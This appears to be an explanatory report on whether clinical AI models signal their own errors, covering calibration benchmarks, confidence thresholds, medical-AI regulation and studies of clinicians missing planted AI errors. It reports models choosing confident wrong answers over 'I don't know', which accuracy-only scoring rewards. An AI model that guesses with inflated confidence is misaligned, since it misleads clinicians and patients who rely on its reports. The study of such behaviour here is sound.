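A well-calibrated tool can still fail to show which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. If a tool is right 90% of the time and gives every output 90% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Confidence helps identify errors only if it tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A common measure of this, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every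 correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The confidence older LLMs reported was little better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 exam questions. The strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

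### Why errors come with high confidence

Calibration holds only for patients like those in the sample used to measure it. Training fits a network to its examples, and for other kinds of patients the network extends whatever patterns it has learned. The softmax has no mechanism for lowering the model's confidence when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Health systems needed very different cut-offs on the Epic sepsis score to catch the same share of cases, so a doctor who moved between them could not have interpreted a score of 30 the same way.

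A system's confidence also depends on its input being right. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, a system may correctly conclude that a patient with those results almost certainly has kidney failure, even though the patient in the bed is healthy. A plausibility check would catch an impossible value, but the values from a swapped sample are usually plausible because they come from a real person. Similarly, a model given the scribe's note with the missing "null" would have had good grounds to flag multiple sclerosis.

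LLMs signal uncertainty better when gaps in the evidence are visible in the text. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on 45 invented cases that varied in how strong, consistent and complete the evidence was. Confidence fell when information was missing and rose as the evidence became more decisive, and the AUROC was 0.876. But errors clustered in cases with conflicting evidence, which is common in medicine, and the model was overconfident in those cases.

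Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that telling models the information might be incomplete had little effect on their confidence. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5% and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers count this as a failure, which seems harsh. The questions still contained all the same facts, and the models answered about as many correctly, so there was no good reason for confidence to drop much.

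Another cause is how developers test and train LLMs. Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that can't tell which of four options is right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know." If the exam also deducts w points for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)w points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50% when w is 1 and 90% when w is 9. Most benchmarks set w at zero, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that rewarding only accuracy trains models to guess.

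Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, blame a later stage of training, in which developers adjust the model toward answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer a helpful reply to a refusal. Tahermazandarani and colleagues point out that nearly all training tasks have an answer. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its explanation.

### Questions with no right answer

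*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a benchmark that tests whether models guess by including some questions they cannot answer. The benchmark has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer." The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162, because the question is malformed or, in 100 cases, concerns an organ that does not exist.

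All twelve models that Griot and colleagues tested had serious trouble identifying questions they could not answer. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions. With a warning in the prompt that some questions might have no answer, the figure rose to 44.4–51.8%.

Two later studies asked newer models the same questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (May 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with the much smaller gpt-4.1-nano. In September, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev gives probabilities for options that the user supplies, but it writes no text. TypeSafe trained it to make the probabilities match how often the options are right.

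| Model | Accuracy | Chose "None of the above" when correct | Chose "I don't know" when correct | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% | 0.276 | *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.062 | *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% | 0.146 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
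| Jev | 74.8% | 53.9% | 10.5% | 0.063 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |

GPT-6 Sol's 8.6% is odd because the model is newer than GPT-5.5. The likeliest explanation is the wording of the test. In the May study, the models had to state with each answer whether more information was needed, which hints that it might be. The September prompt contained no such hint, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't tell the models that some questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o's jump after a warning fits this explanation. If it is right, whether a model indicates that it can't answer depends at least as much on the wording of the question as on the model, and a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to add the warning.

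GPT-6 Sol also made most of its errors, about 148 of 237, on unanswerable questions. It got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right. Its confidence was at least 90% in 180 of the 237 errors.

The "I don't know" column slightly understates the models' performance. When asked about the fictional organ, Jev chose "None of the above" 38 times out of 100, which is harmless and arguably correct, but it chose a definite medical answer 52 times.

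Guo and colleagues tested 15 open LLMs, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on ordinary multiple-choice questions from which they had removed the right answer. The hardest questions came from JAMA's Clinical Challenges, which present complex real cases and ask "What would you do next?" with four choices. The researchers replaced the correct choice with an option to decline the other three, and varied its wording. GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it read "None of the Above," 25% of the time when it read "I don't know," and 20% when it read "I need assistance." Otherwise it chose a wrong course of action.

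Some of that drop may come from the different meanings of the two options. A model that has worked out the right next step and sees that it isn't listed can truthfully choose "None of the Above," whereas "I don't know" would be false. This difference does not make the wrong choices any safer, and it does not explain the results when Guo and colleagues offered both options together and told the models to choose "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide. On the JAMA cases, the 17 models chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and picked a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on each of the three question sets.

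Giving a model the option to answer "I don't know" can increase its wrong answers. On the JAMA cases, adding the option raised GPT-5.2's wrong answers by three percentage points when the model answered directly, but lowered them by six when it reasoned step by step first. On easier exam questions, the pattern reversed. A hospital therefore could not safely assume that adding the option to a model would reduce its errors.

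Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a larger "humility deficit," the gap between how often a model finds the right answer when it is present and how often it declines to answer when it is absent. This gap can grow even when models get better at both, if accuracy improves faster. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 declined about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for the older GPT-4o.

Counting only refusals can also miss uncertainty that shows in a model's confidence scores. In the experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, when the correct option was missing, GPT-5 chose "Insufficient information" for 19% of questions and GPT-4o for 38%. But GPT-5's average confidence on these questions was 69%, down from 81% on the intact ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. Although GPT-5 declined less often, it would have been safer in a hospital that sent every answer with a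 confidence of 80% or less to a clinician. That rule would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's.

### How many errors a threshold catches

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each. GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis in 82.4% of them and made about 161 errors. It gave a confidence of at least 90% in 71.1% of the cases, about 651, and was right in 91.1% of those.

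Suppose a hospital had accepted those 651 answers and sent the other 264 to doctors. The doctors would have received about 103 of the 161 errors, mixed with 161 correct answers. That is a far better use of their time than rereading all 915 cases. But the hospital would have let through 58 high-confidence errors, roughly one in eleven of the accepted answers.

Jev did much worse on these cases, with an AUROC of 0.645. Even among the sixth of its answers with the highest confidence, about one in four was wrong. On MetaMedQA, by contrast, it was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol and made only 14% of its errors at 90% confidence or more, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Sol. But it was not the better choice there, because when each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were too high, but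 they ranked its answers well enough. A hospital can allow for inflated scores by setting a higher threshold, though it can't correct a poor ranking.

A threshold also needs testing on the task at hand. In a set of 500 questions about research abstracts, experts had marked 55 abstracts as inconclusive. GPT-6 Sol recognized 14 of these and Jev 15. All of these tests gave the models options to choose from, which makes the questions easier, and clinicians seldom supply four candidate diagnoses when they type a question into a chatbot. The older model o1 got 61.9% of the DiagnosisArena cases right with options and 31.1% without them.

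### Radiology's Last Exam

The first version of RadLE, a test of AI on difficult medical images, used 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. The prompt told the models to name a single diagnosis and forbade any statement of uncertainty, so the test could not reward a model for withholding an uncertain diagnosis. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update from the same laboratory.

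According to The Decoder, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and lets a model answer "I don't know." The model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns ten points, a wrong answer with the same confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000.

Under these rules, a model can score much higher by sometimes answering "I don't know". For example, a model that gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong, always with full confidence, would gain 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

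Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower, although its raw accuracy was the highest of the models and nearly equal to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a human. Open models and models built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The laboratory plans to add newer models as they appear, so these rankings will soon be out of date.

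The scoring rewards a model for declining when the odds are poor, but not for distinguishing 60% confidence from 95%. Because gains and losses are equal, claiming full confidence earns the most points on average whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Equal gains and losses may also greatly understate the harm of a missed cancer. A hospital that thought so would want a larger penalty for confident misdiagnoses, and would see more cases passed on.

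### Models that review clinical answers

A hospital can also have a model check a finished answer, whether it came from that model, another system or a person. The models that Boie and colleagues tested did a simple version of this when they gave their own answers a numerical rating, but they didn't correct the answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' ability to judge their own performance, cites work in which LLMs were largely overconfident and, unlike people in the same research, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done.

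Using AI to check someone else's text looks more promising. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test in which a general-purpose model found a larger share of the internal errors in radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. A careful reader could find such errors from the text alone, for example when a report describes the left kidney and then draws a conclusion about the right one. A model that reads only the report cannot detect that the radiologist, or another AI, overlooked a bleed on the scan.

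Another option, when a reference exists, is to compare the report with it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite a study that used Jev to score how well AI-written radiology reports agreed factually with reference reports. Jev's scores and experts' error counts had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.40 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means that they ranked a pair of reports in the same order about 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That may be good enough to choose which reports a person should read first, but not to accept the others unread.

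A second model helps most when its errors differ from the first model's. If both learned from similar text and read the same faulty record, they may agree on the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Similarly, Omar says that if models are all overconfident in the same way, pooling their answers may strengthen that overconfidence instead of correcting it.

### Can clinical AI notice its errors?

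Clinical AI can partly signal that it may be wrong, and it does so better than it used to. On the same MetaMedQA questions, the AUROC was 0.582 for gpt-4.1-nano and 0.819 for GPT-5.5. Some of that difference comes from size, since gpt-4.1-nano is a small model, but in Omar's results even the best models of the GPT-4o generation barely separated their right answers from wrong ones. Developers can also train models to signal uncertainty better. The survey of metacognition reports that rewarding models for judging their own accuracy consistently improved how well their expressed uncertainty matched their actual uncertainty.

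A good current model can flag well over half of its factual errors for clinicians to review if the hospital sets a sensible confidence threshold and tests it on its own patients. The remaining errors are those the model makes with high confidence, so the clinician gets no warning about them.

Her own confidence may not help her much either. In a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital, professionals reading difficult X-rays diagnosed correctly only about 37% of the time but remained highly confident (Guetta, 2026, *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, ynet, in Hebrew). The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 did much better, and outscored every model, but still earned slightly less than half of the available points.

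## What are clinicians expected to do when they check AI output?

When an AI system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the patient depends on whoever reads its output to catch the error. Hospitals call this person the "human in the loop," but the phrase covers very different jobs. A doctor who considers a treatment recommendation while seeing the patient can still change the whole plan, whereas an auditor who reads a sample of last month's prescriptions is too late to change what those patients took.

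### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | When | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, clinician decides | A score or recommendation, the record and usually the patient | Before the decision | The whole decision |
| AI drafts, clinician signs | A finished note, letter or report | Before it enters the record | Any of the text |
| AI is the second reader | The scan, then the software's marks on it | After her own first reading | Her own findings |
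| AI acts, human audits samples | Some of the completed cases | Days or weeks afterward | Follow-up care and how the system handles future cases |

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a standard model in which the software gives advice and the clinician decides. They object that this gives the clinician only two options. If software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, the clinician can accept the recommendation or make her own decision, which mostly means practicing as she did before the software arrived. The model also appeals to developers commercially, because they can get software to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool.

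Lawton and colleagues prefer two other designs. In one, the software predicts what would happen under each treatment, such as later blood test results or the risk of a heart attack, but doesn't recommend one. In the other, it also talks to the patient and might draw out his worries about starting insulin. In both, the clinician makes the final decision. These designs should reduce errors of value, because patient and doctor discuss the options before anyone recommends one. They do less to reduce errors of fact. A doctor may find a wrong prediction harder to spot than a wrong recommendation, because she can compare a recommendation with what she would have prescribed but is unlikely to have her own estimate of a patient's heart attack risk on each drug.

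A clinician who signs a draft has to check it for omissions as well as false statements. She was usually present for whatever the draft describes, which may make checking easier, but nothing on the page shows her what is missing. Checking also depends on whether the original still exists. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report can look at the scan again, while a general practitioner who signs a scribe's note at the end of the day has only her memory, unless the practice keeps a recording.

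When software is used as a second reader, the radiologist sees its marks only after making her own assessment, so they cannot influence her first impression. This adds to her usual work. Breast screening can be an exception, because many European programs have two radiologists read each mammogram, and software that took over one of those readings would save time. Somebody would still have to settle the cases in which the software and the remaining radiologist disagreed.

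Unlike the other three arrangements, audits come too late to stop an error from reaching the patient. Suppose software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and 20 of the renewals are dangerous. An auditor who reads a random 5% should expect to find one of the 20, and has about a 36% chance of finding none, even if she recognizes every error she sees. Audits can show that a system has become much worse or uncover a common fault for the developer to fix, but most of the patients with dangerous renewals would have to rely on a pharmacist or notice the problem themselves.

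### One review, step by step

Suppose the diabetes software recommends insulin for a man of 74 who lives alone. A thorough doctor would first check the coded data the software took from his record, including whether the drug list matches what he takes and whether the blood results are his. She also has to know when a correct result can mislead. For example, HbA1c, the usual test of long-term blood sugar, can be unreliable after a blood transfusion. These checks might take a minute or two if the software lists the data it used. If it doesn't, she can only guess which parts of the record to check.

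The doctor then forms an independent view of what the patient needs. This takes ordinary clinical knowledge and about as long as deciding without the software, which is why Habli and colleagues thought a careful doctor might gain little from such advice. Her view is hardly independent if the recommendation is already on her screen. Lawton and colleagues expect that even a doctor who replaces the software's decision with her own will usually have been influenced by it.

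A clinician can compare her own view with the software's in seconds when the output is "start insulin", but she needs much longer when it is a two-page letter. If the two views agree, she will probably stop checking. That is reasonable for most patients, though she and the software may both have relied on the same wrong blood result.

Investigating a disagreement with the software can take a clinician far longer. She can find out more about the software or about the patient, perhaps by repeating the test. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a doctor who does not know that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She might have to read a technical document or contact the developer to find this out, and neither fits into a short appointment. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she must still choose between trusting the software and largely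 ignoring it, even if she worked out her own answer beforehand.

To decide, she needs the authority to depart from the advice. She also needs to talk to the patient, who may be unwilling to inject himself or afraid of his blood sugar falling too low at night when nobody is there to help.

Finally, she records what the software advised, what she did and why. Otherwise, anyone who reviews the case later will struggle to tell whether an error began with the software or with her. The entry takes a minute, but a mistake here can undo the rest of the check. For example, the reviewer of the London patient's summary found the false diagnoses but then saved the wrong version.

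If the whole check took five minutes per patient, a doctor who received advice on 25 patients a day would spend more than two hours checking it. Unless the software saved her that much time elsewhere, she would have to drop something. Forming an independent view is the easiest step to drop, because it takes the most effort and nobody else can see whether she has done it.

### What the rules ask of the checker

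Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes the checker's job for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

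One person may not be able to do all of this. A ward doctor can disregard a sepsis score, but she usually cannot switch it off for the whole hospital. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, so a hospital could train its staff well and still give them too many outputs to check.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed August 2, 2028. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly. It could then add similar requirements to the rules for devices but would not have to copy the existing ones.

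In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can check its reasoning and it meets three other conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally use, and it must support or advise a health professional. She must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. Image readers such as the thyroid tool do not qualify because they analyze medical images, however clearly they show the basis for their output.

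The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing, so that clinicians can review its recommendations independently. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify for the exemption, because a clinician would not have time for that review. The 2022 version listed alarms for sepsis and stroke as examples of software the FDA would regulate.

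The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In its new guidance, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when there is only one good treatment, but it also removes a small prompt to think, because a doctor who receives a list at least has to choose from it.

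The American test depends on what the developer intends and provides, not on what doctors do. Software can meet the fourth condition even if most users never open the explanation, so a developer benefits from making a check possible whether or not anybody carries it out.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, which has no legal force, calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions. It also recommends "human warranty," in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system at agreed points of supervision, both during its development and after its release. People reviewing hundreds of cases can notice a pattern, such as worse advice for one ethnic group, that no doctor could see in a single consultation.

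NHS England places more responsibility on the individual clinician. According to Lawton and colleagues, its guidance requires a health professional to take the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Its rule that users of AI scribes must check every note is more concrete than the requirement to "take the final decision", which could describe all six steps of the diabetes review or a single click.

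### Can AI hold a medical license?

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output of a medical system, so it does not rule out software that acts alone and is audited later. In the United States, some people want to license such software. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), a JAMA Network article, links the clinician shortage to demand for AI agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review." The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee AI service providers. Utah is already piloting autonomous prescribing, as Henry (2026) notes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

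The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, opposes this. In November 2026 it announced a policy that rules out licensing AI as a physician, under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In its press release, it distinguished AI that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

The policy builds on the AMA's earlier call for physicians to be actively engaged in reviewing and validating AI outputs, reported in *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025). At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The new policies also oppose insurers' use of autonomous systems in place of a physician's review, according to *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce). A resolution proposed within the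 AMA that year went further, asking for model legislation to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers."

A framework that the AMA released in October seems more open to change. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves, and requires evidence before such AI is given clinical authority (Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, also describes questions it raises about liability). The October and November positions are compatible if a licensed doctor delegates limited tasks to software that has been shown to work, but they would conflict if enough evidence could entitle software to practice alone.

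Doctors have a professional interest in this dispute. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) places another AMA framework, in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to care, within a debate over whether AI will replace them. The AMA may still be right, but its policy is not law, because the states decide who may practice medicine. A ban on licenses for AI would not guarantee much checking either, because a doctor who nominally supervised 1,000 AI decisions a day would comply with it.

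### What clinicians say they can check

All these rules depend on a checker who knows enough to disagree with the software. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop, evaluate or introduce AI in health care. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently, so they had to trust others, often the developers, along with review boards and the bodies that approve software for their hospitals.

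The eight clinicians in this study are too few to represent the profession, and all worked in academic or specialized centers. Mingels and colleagues think the volunteers were probably more interested in AI than most clinicians. If so, the average clinician may be even less able to assess these systems. The researchers had invited 26 clinicians, and eight of the 18 who declined said they lacked time.

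The clinicians mostly wanted to know when a model applied, where it failed and how much weight to give it against their own judgment, rather than more about its inner workings. One said that doctors would need AI specialists and "won't have to understand everything either." The AI experts emphasized measures of performance more. One thought that doctors knew roughly how to read an AUC (also called the AUROC), but that most probably assumed the figure held for every patient. A doctor who believes this will not suspect that a system with an excellent overall score might perform poorly for the patient she is treating.

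Some clinicians taught themselves by experimenting. One said that, for an unusually vital 80-year-old, they would enter an age of 70 and see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This quickly shows how much the software's prediction depends on age, which is useful when investigating a disagreement. But it is a poor way to improve the prediction, because the software was trained on data from people who really were 70. If it already takes fitness into account, the false age also counts the patient's good health twice.

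A doctor who cannot assess a model can still verify a blood result, form her own view and ask the patient what he wants, so the interviews do not show that clinicians are unable to check outputs. But when she and the software disagree, which is when the check matters most, she lacks a good basis for deciding whether she or the software is right. Article 14 at least requires developers and hospitals to help her with this, unlike a rule that only requires her to make the final decision.

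Doctors normally rely on institutions. Nobody expects a general practitioner to test the chemistry of the tablets she prescribes, because regulators and manufacturers have done so and she knows roughly what their approval means. The Dutch clinicians had no such assurance about AI. One of them believed that the EU's Medical Device Regulation covered privacy and reliability but had no clinical validation step, and wanted something like the phased trials for new medicines. The regulation does require a clinical evaluation, although it does not prescribe the phases of a drug trial. So this clinician was relying on regulators without knowing what evidence they required from the developer.

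## How often do clinicians catch the errors?

Researchers usually study how often clinicians catch AI errors by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the clinicians miss. Clinicians in these experiments catch between a fifth and two-thirds of the errors, depending on the task and on what counts as a catch. Very few researchers have measured how many errors clinicians catch in real clinics.

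### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports. Each physician read 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message describing a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

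Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. They had read it closely enough to want to change something, so careless clicking explains only part of the result. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

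The study had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, especially at the end of a long list of messages.

### Flawed advice on diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. Half had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

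Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the participants' reasoning. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which participants put the right diagnosis first, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

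These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because only half of that group's cases included one. If all the harm fell on the three flawed cases, participants lost about 28 points on each and still put the right diagnosis first in roughly six out of ten. This doesn't mean they caught six errors in ten, because only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest never saw its advice.

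The course evidently did not protect them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested prompting physicians instead.

### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's result shows the general effect of wrong information and not automation bias, which is specific to advice from a machine. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague will probably do worse too. Both groups in the trial got advice from ChatGPT, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the source.

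They are right about what the trial can prove. Settling the matter would require a third group of physicians who received the same flawed recommendations but believed a human colleague had written them. If that group also scored about 73%, it would mean the physicians struggled with wrong advice in general. If it scored well above that, deference to software would be part of the explanation.

Qazi's control group had good advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by errors with the loss of useful help. Testing whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone would require a group with no advice. Other research suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy below its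 baseline.

Whether the physician would have believed a colleague just as readily makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to a hospital choosing a remedy. If staff accept wrong advice from anyone who sounds competent, warning them that software makes errors will achieve little.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones software makes itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using real errors from their system, CORA, an LLM that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and its sources.

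CORA helped overall. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. Sorting the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right gives a less comfortable picture:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

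When the software was wrong, the physicians' final answers were right about a third of the time, down from about half at first. Those who started out right kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions, or 65%. No one who started out wrong reached the right answer when CORA was wrong too. Because each physician's final answers are compared with their own first answers, this is better evidence than Qazi's that wrong advice makes people do worse than they did alone. It doesn't show whether they distrusted their own judgment or trusted the software. And since nobody reconsidered their answers without CORA, some of the 110 corrections may have come simply from thinking again.

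Pathologists appeared to give up correct judgments less often. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumor cells. The experts made their estimates first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

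In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the cutoff followed the software to the wrong side. The software corrected an expert's error in another 29. By this measure it did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

The 7% cannot be compared with the two-thirds of errors that physicians in Biro's study missed, because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the software was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. The figure would be higher as a share of only the cases in which the expert was initially right and the software was wrong. Some of the 38 may also have had nothing to do with the software, since an expert who writes 23% one week could easily write 27% for the same image two weeks later.

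The best-known figures, which are older and worse, come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

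No AI system produced the suggestions, which is one reason *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The radiologists also did not read any mammograms unaided, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to read even without them. The gap between junior and senior radiologists is more informative, because all of them saw the same kinds of errors. Rosbach's group also found that more experienced experts relied less on the software.

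### Why clinicians miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Psychologists measure how far advice moves a person with the weight of advice, where I is her initial estimate, A the advice and F her final estimate:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the software's 60% and settles on 40% has given the software's estimate a weight of (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.5. Her compromise is reasonable if the software is about as reliable as she is. But if her first estimate was correct, she has moved above the 25% threshold without needing to believe the software was infallible, and the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too few tumor cells and trust the result.

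In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of their experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that experts gave the software's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. They take this as evidence of anchoring, but it is weak evidence, because they also note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent. (People usually give advice a weight of around 0.3.) The experts' difficulty was in telling when the software's estimate deserved less weight.

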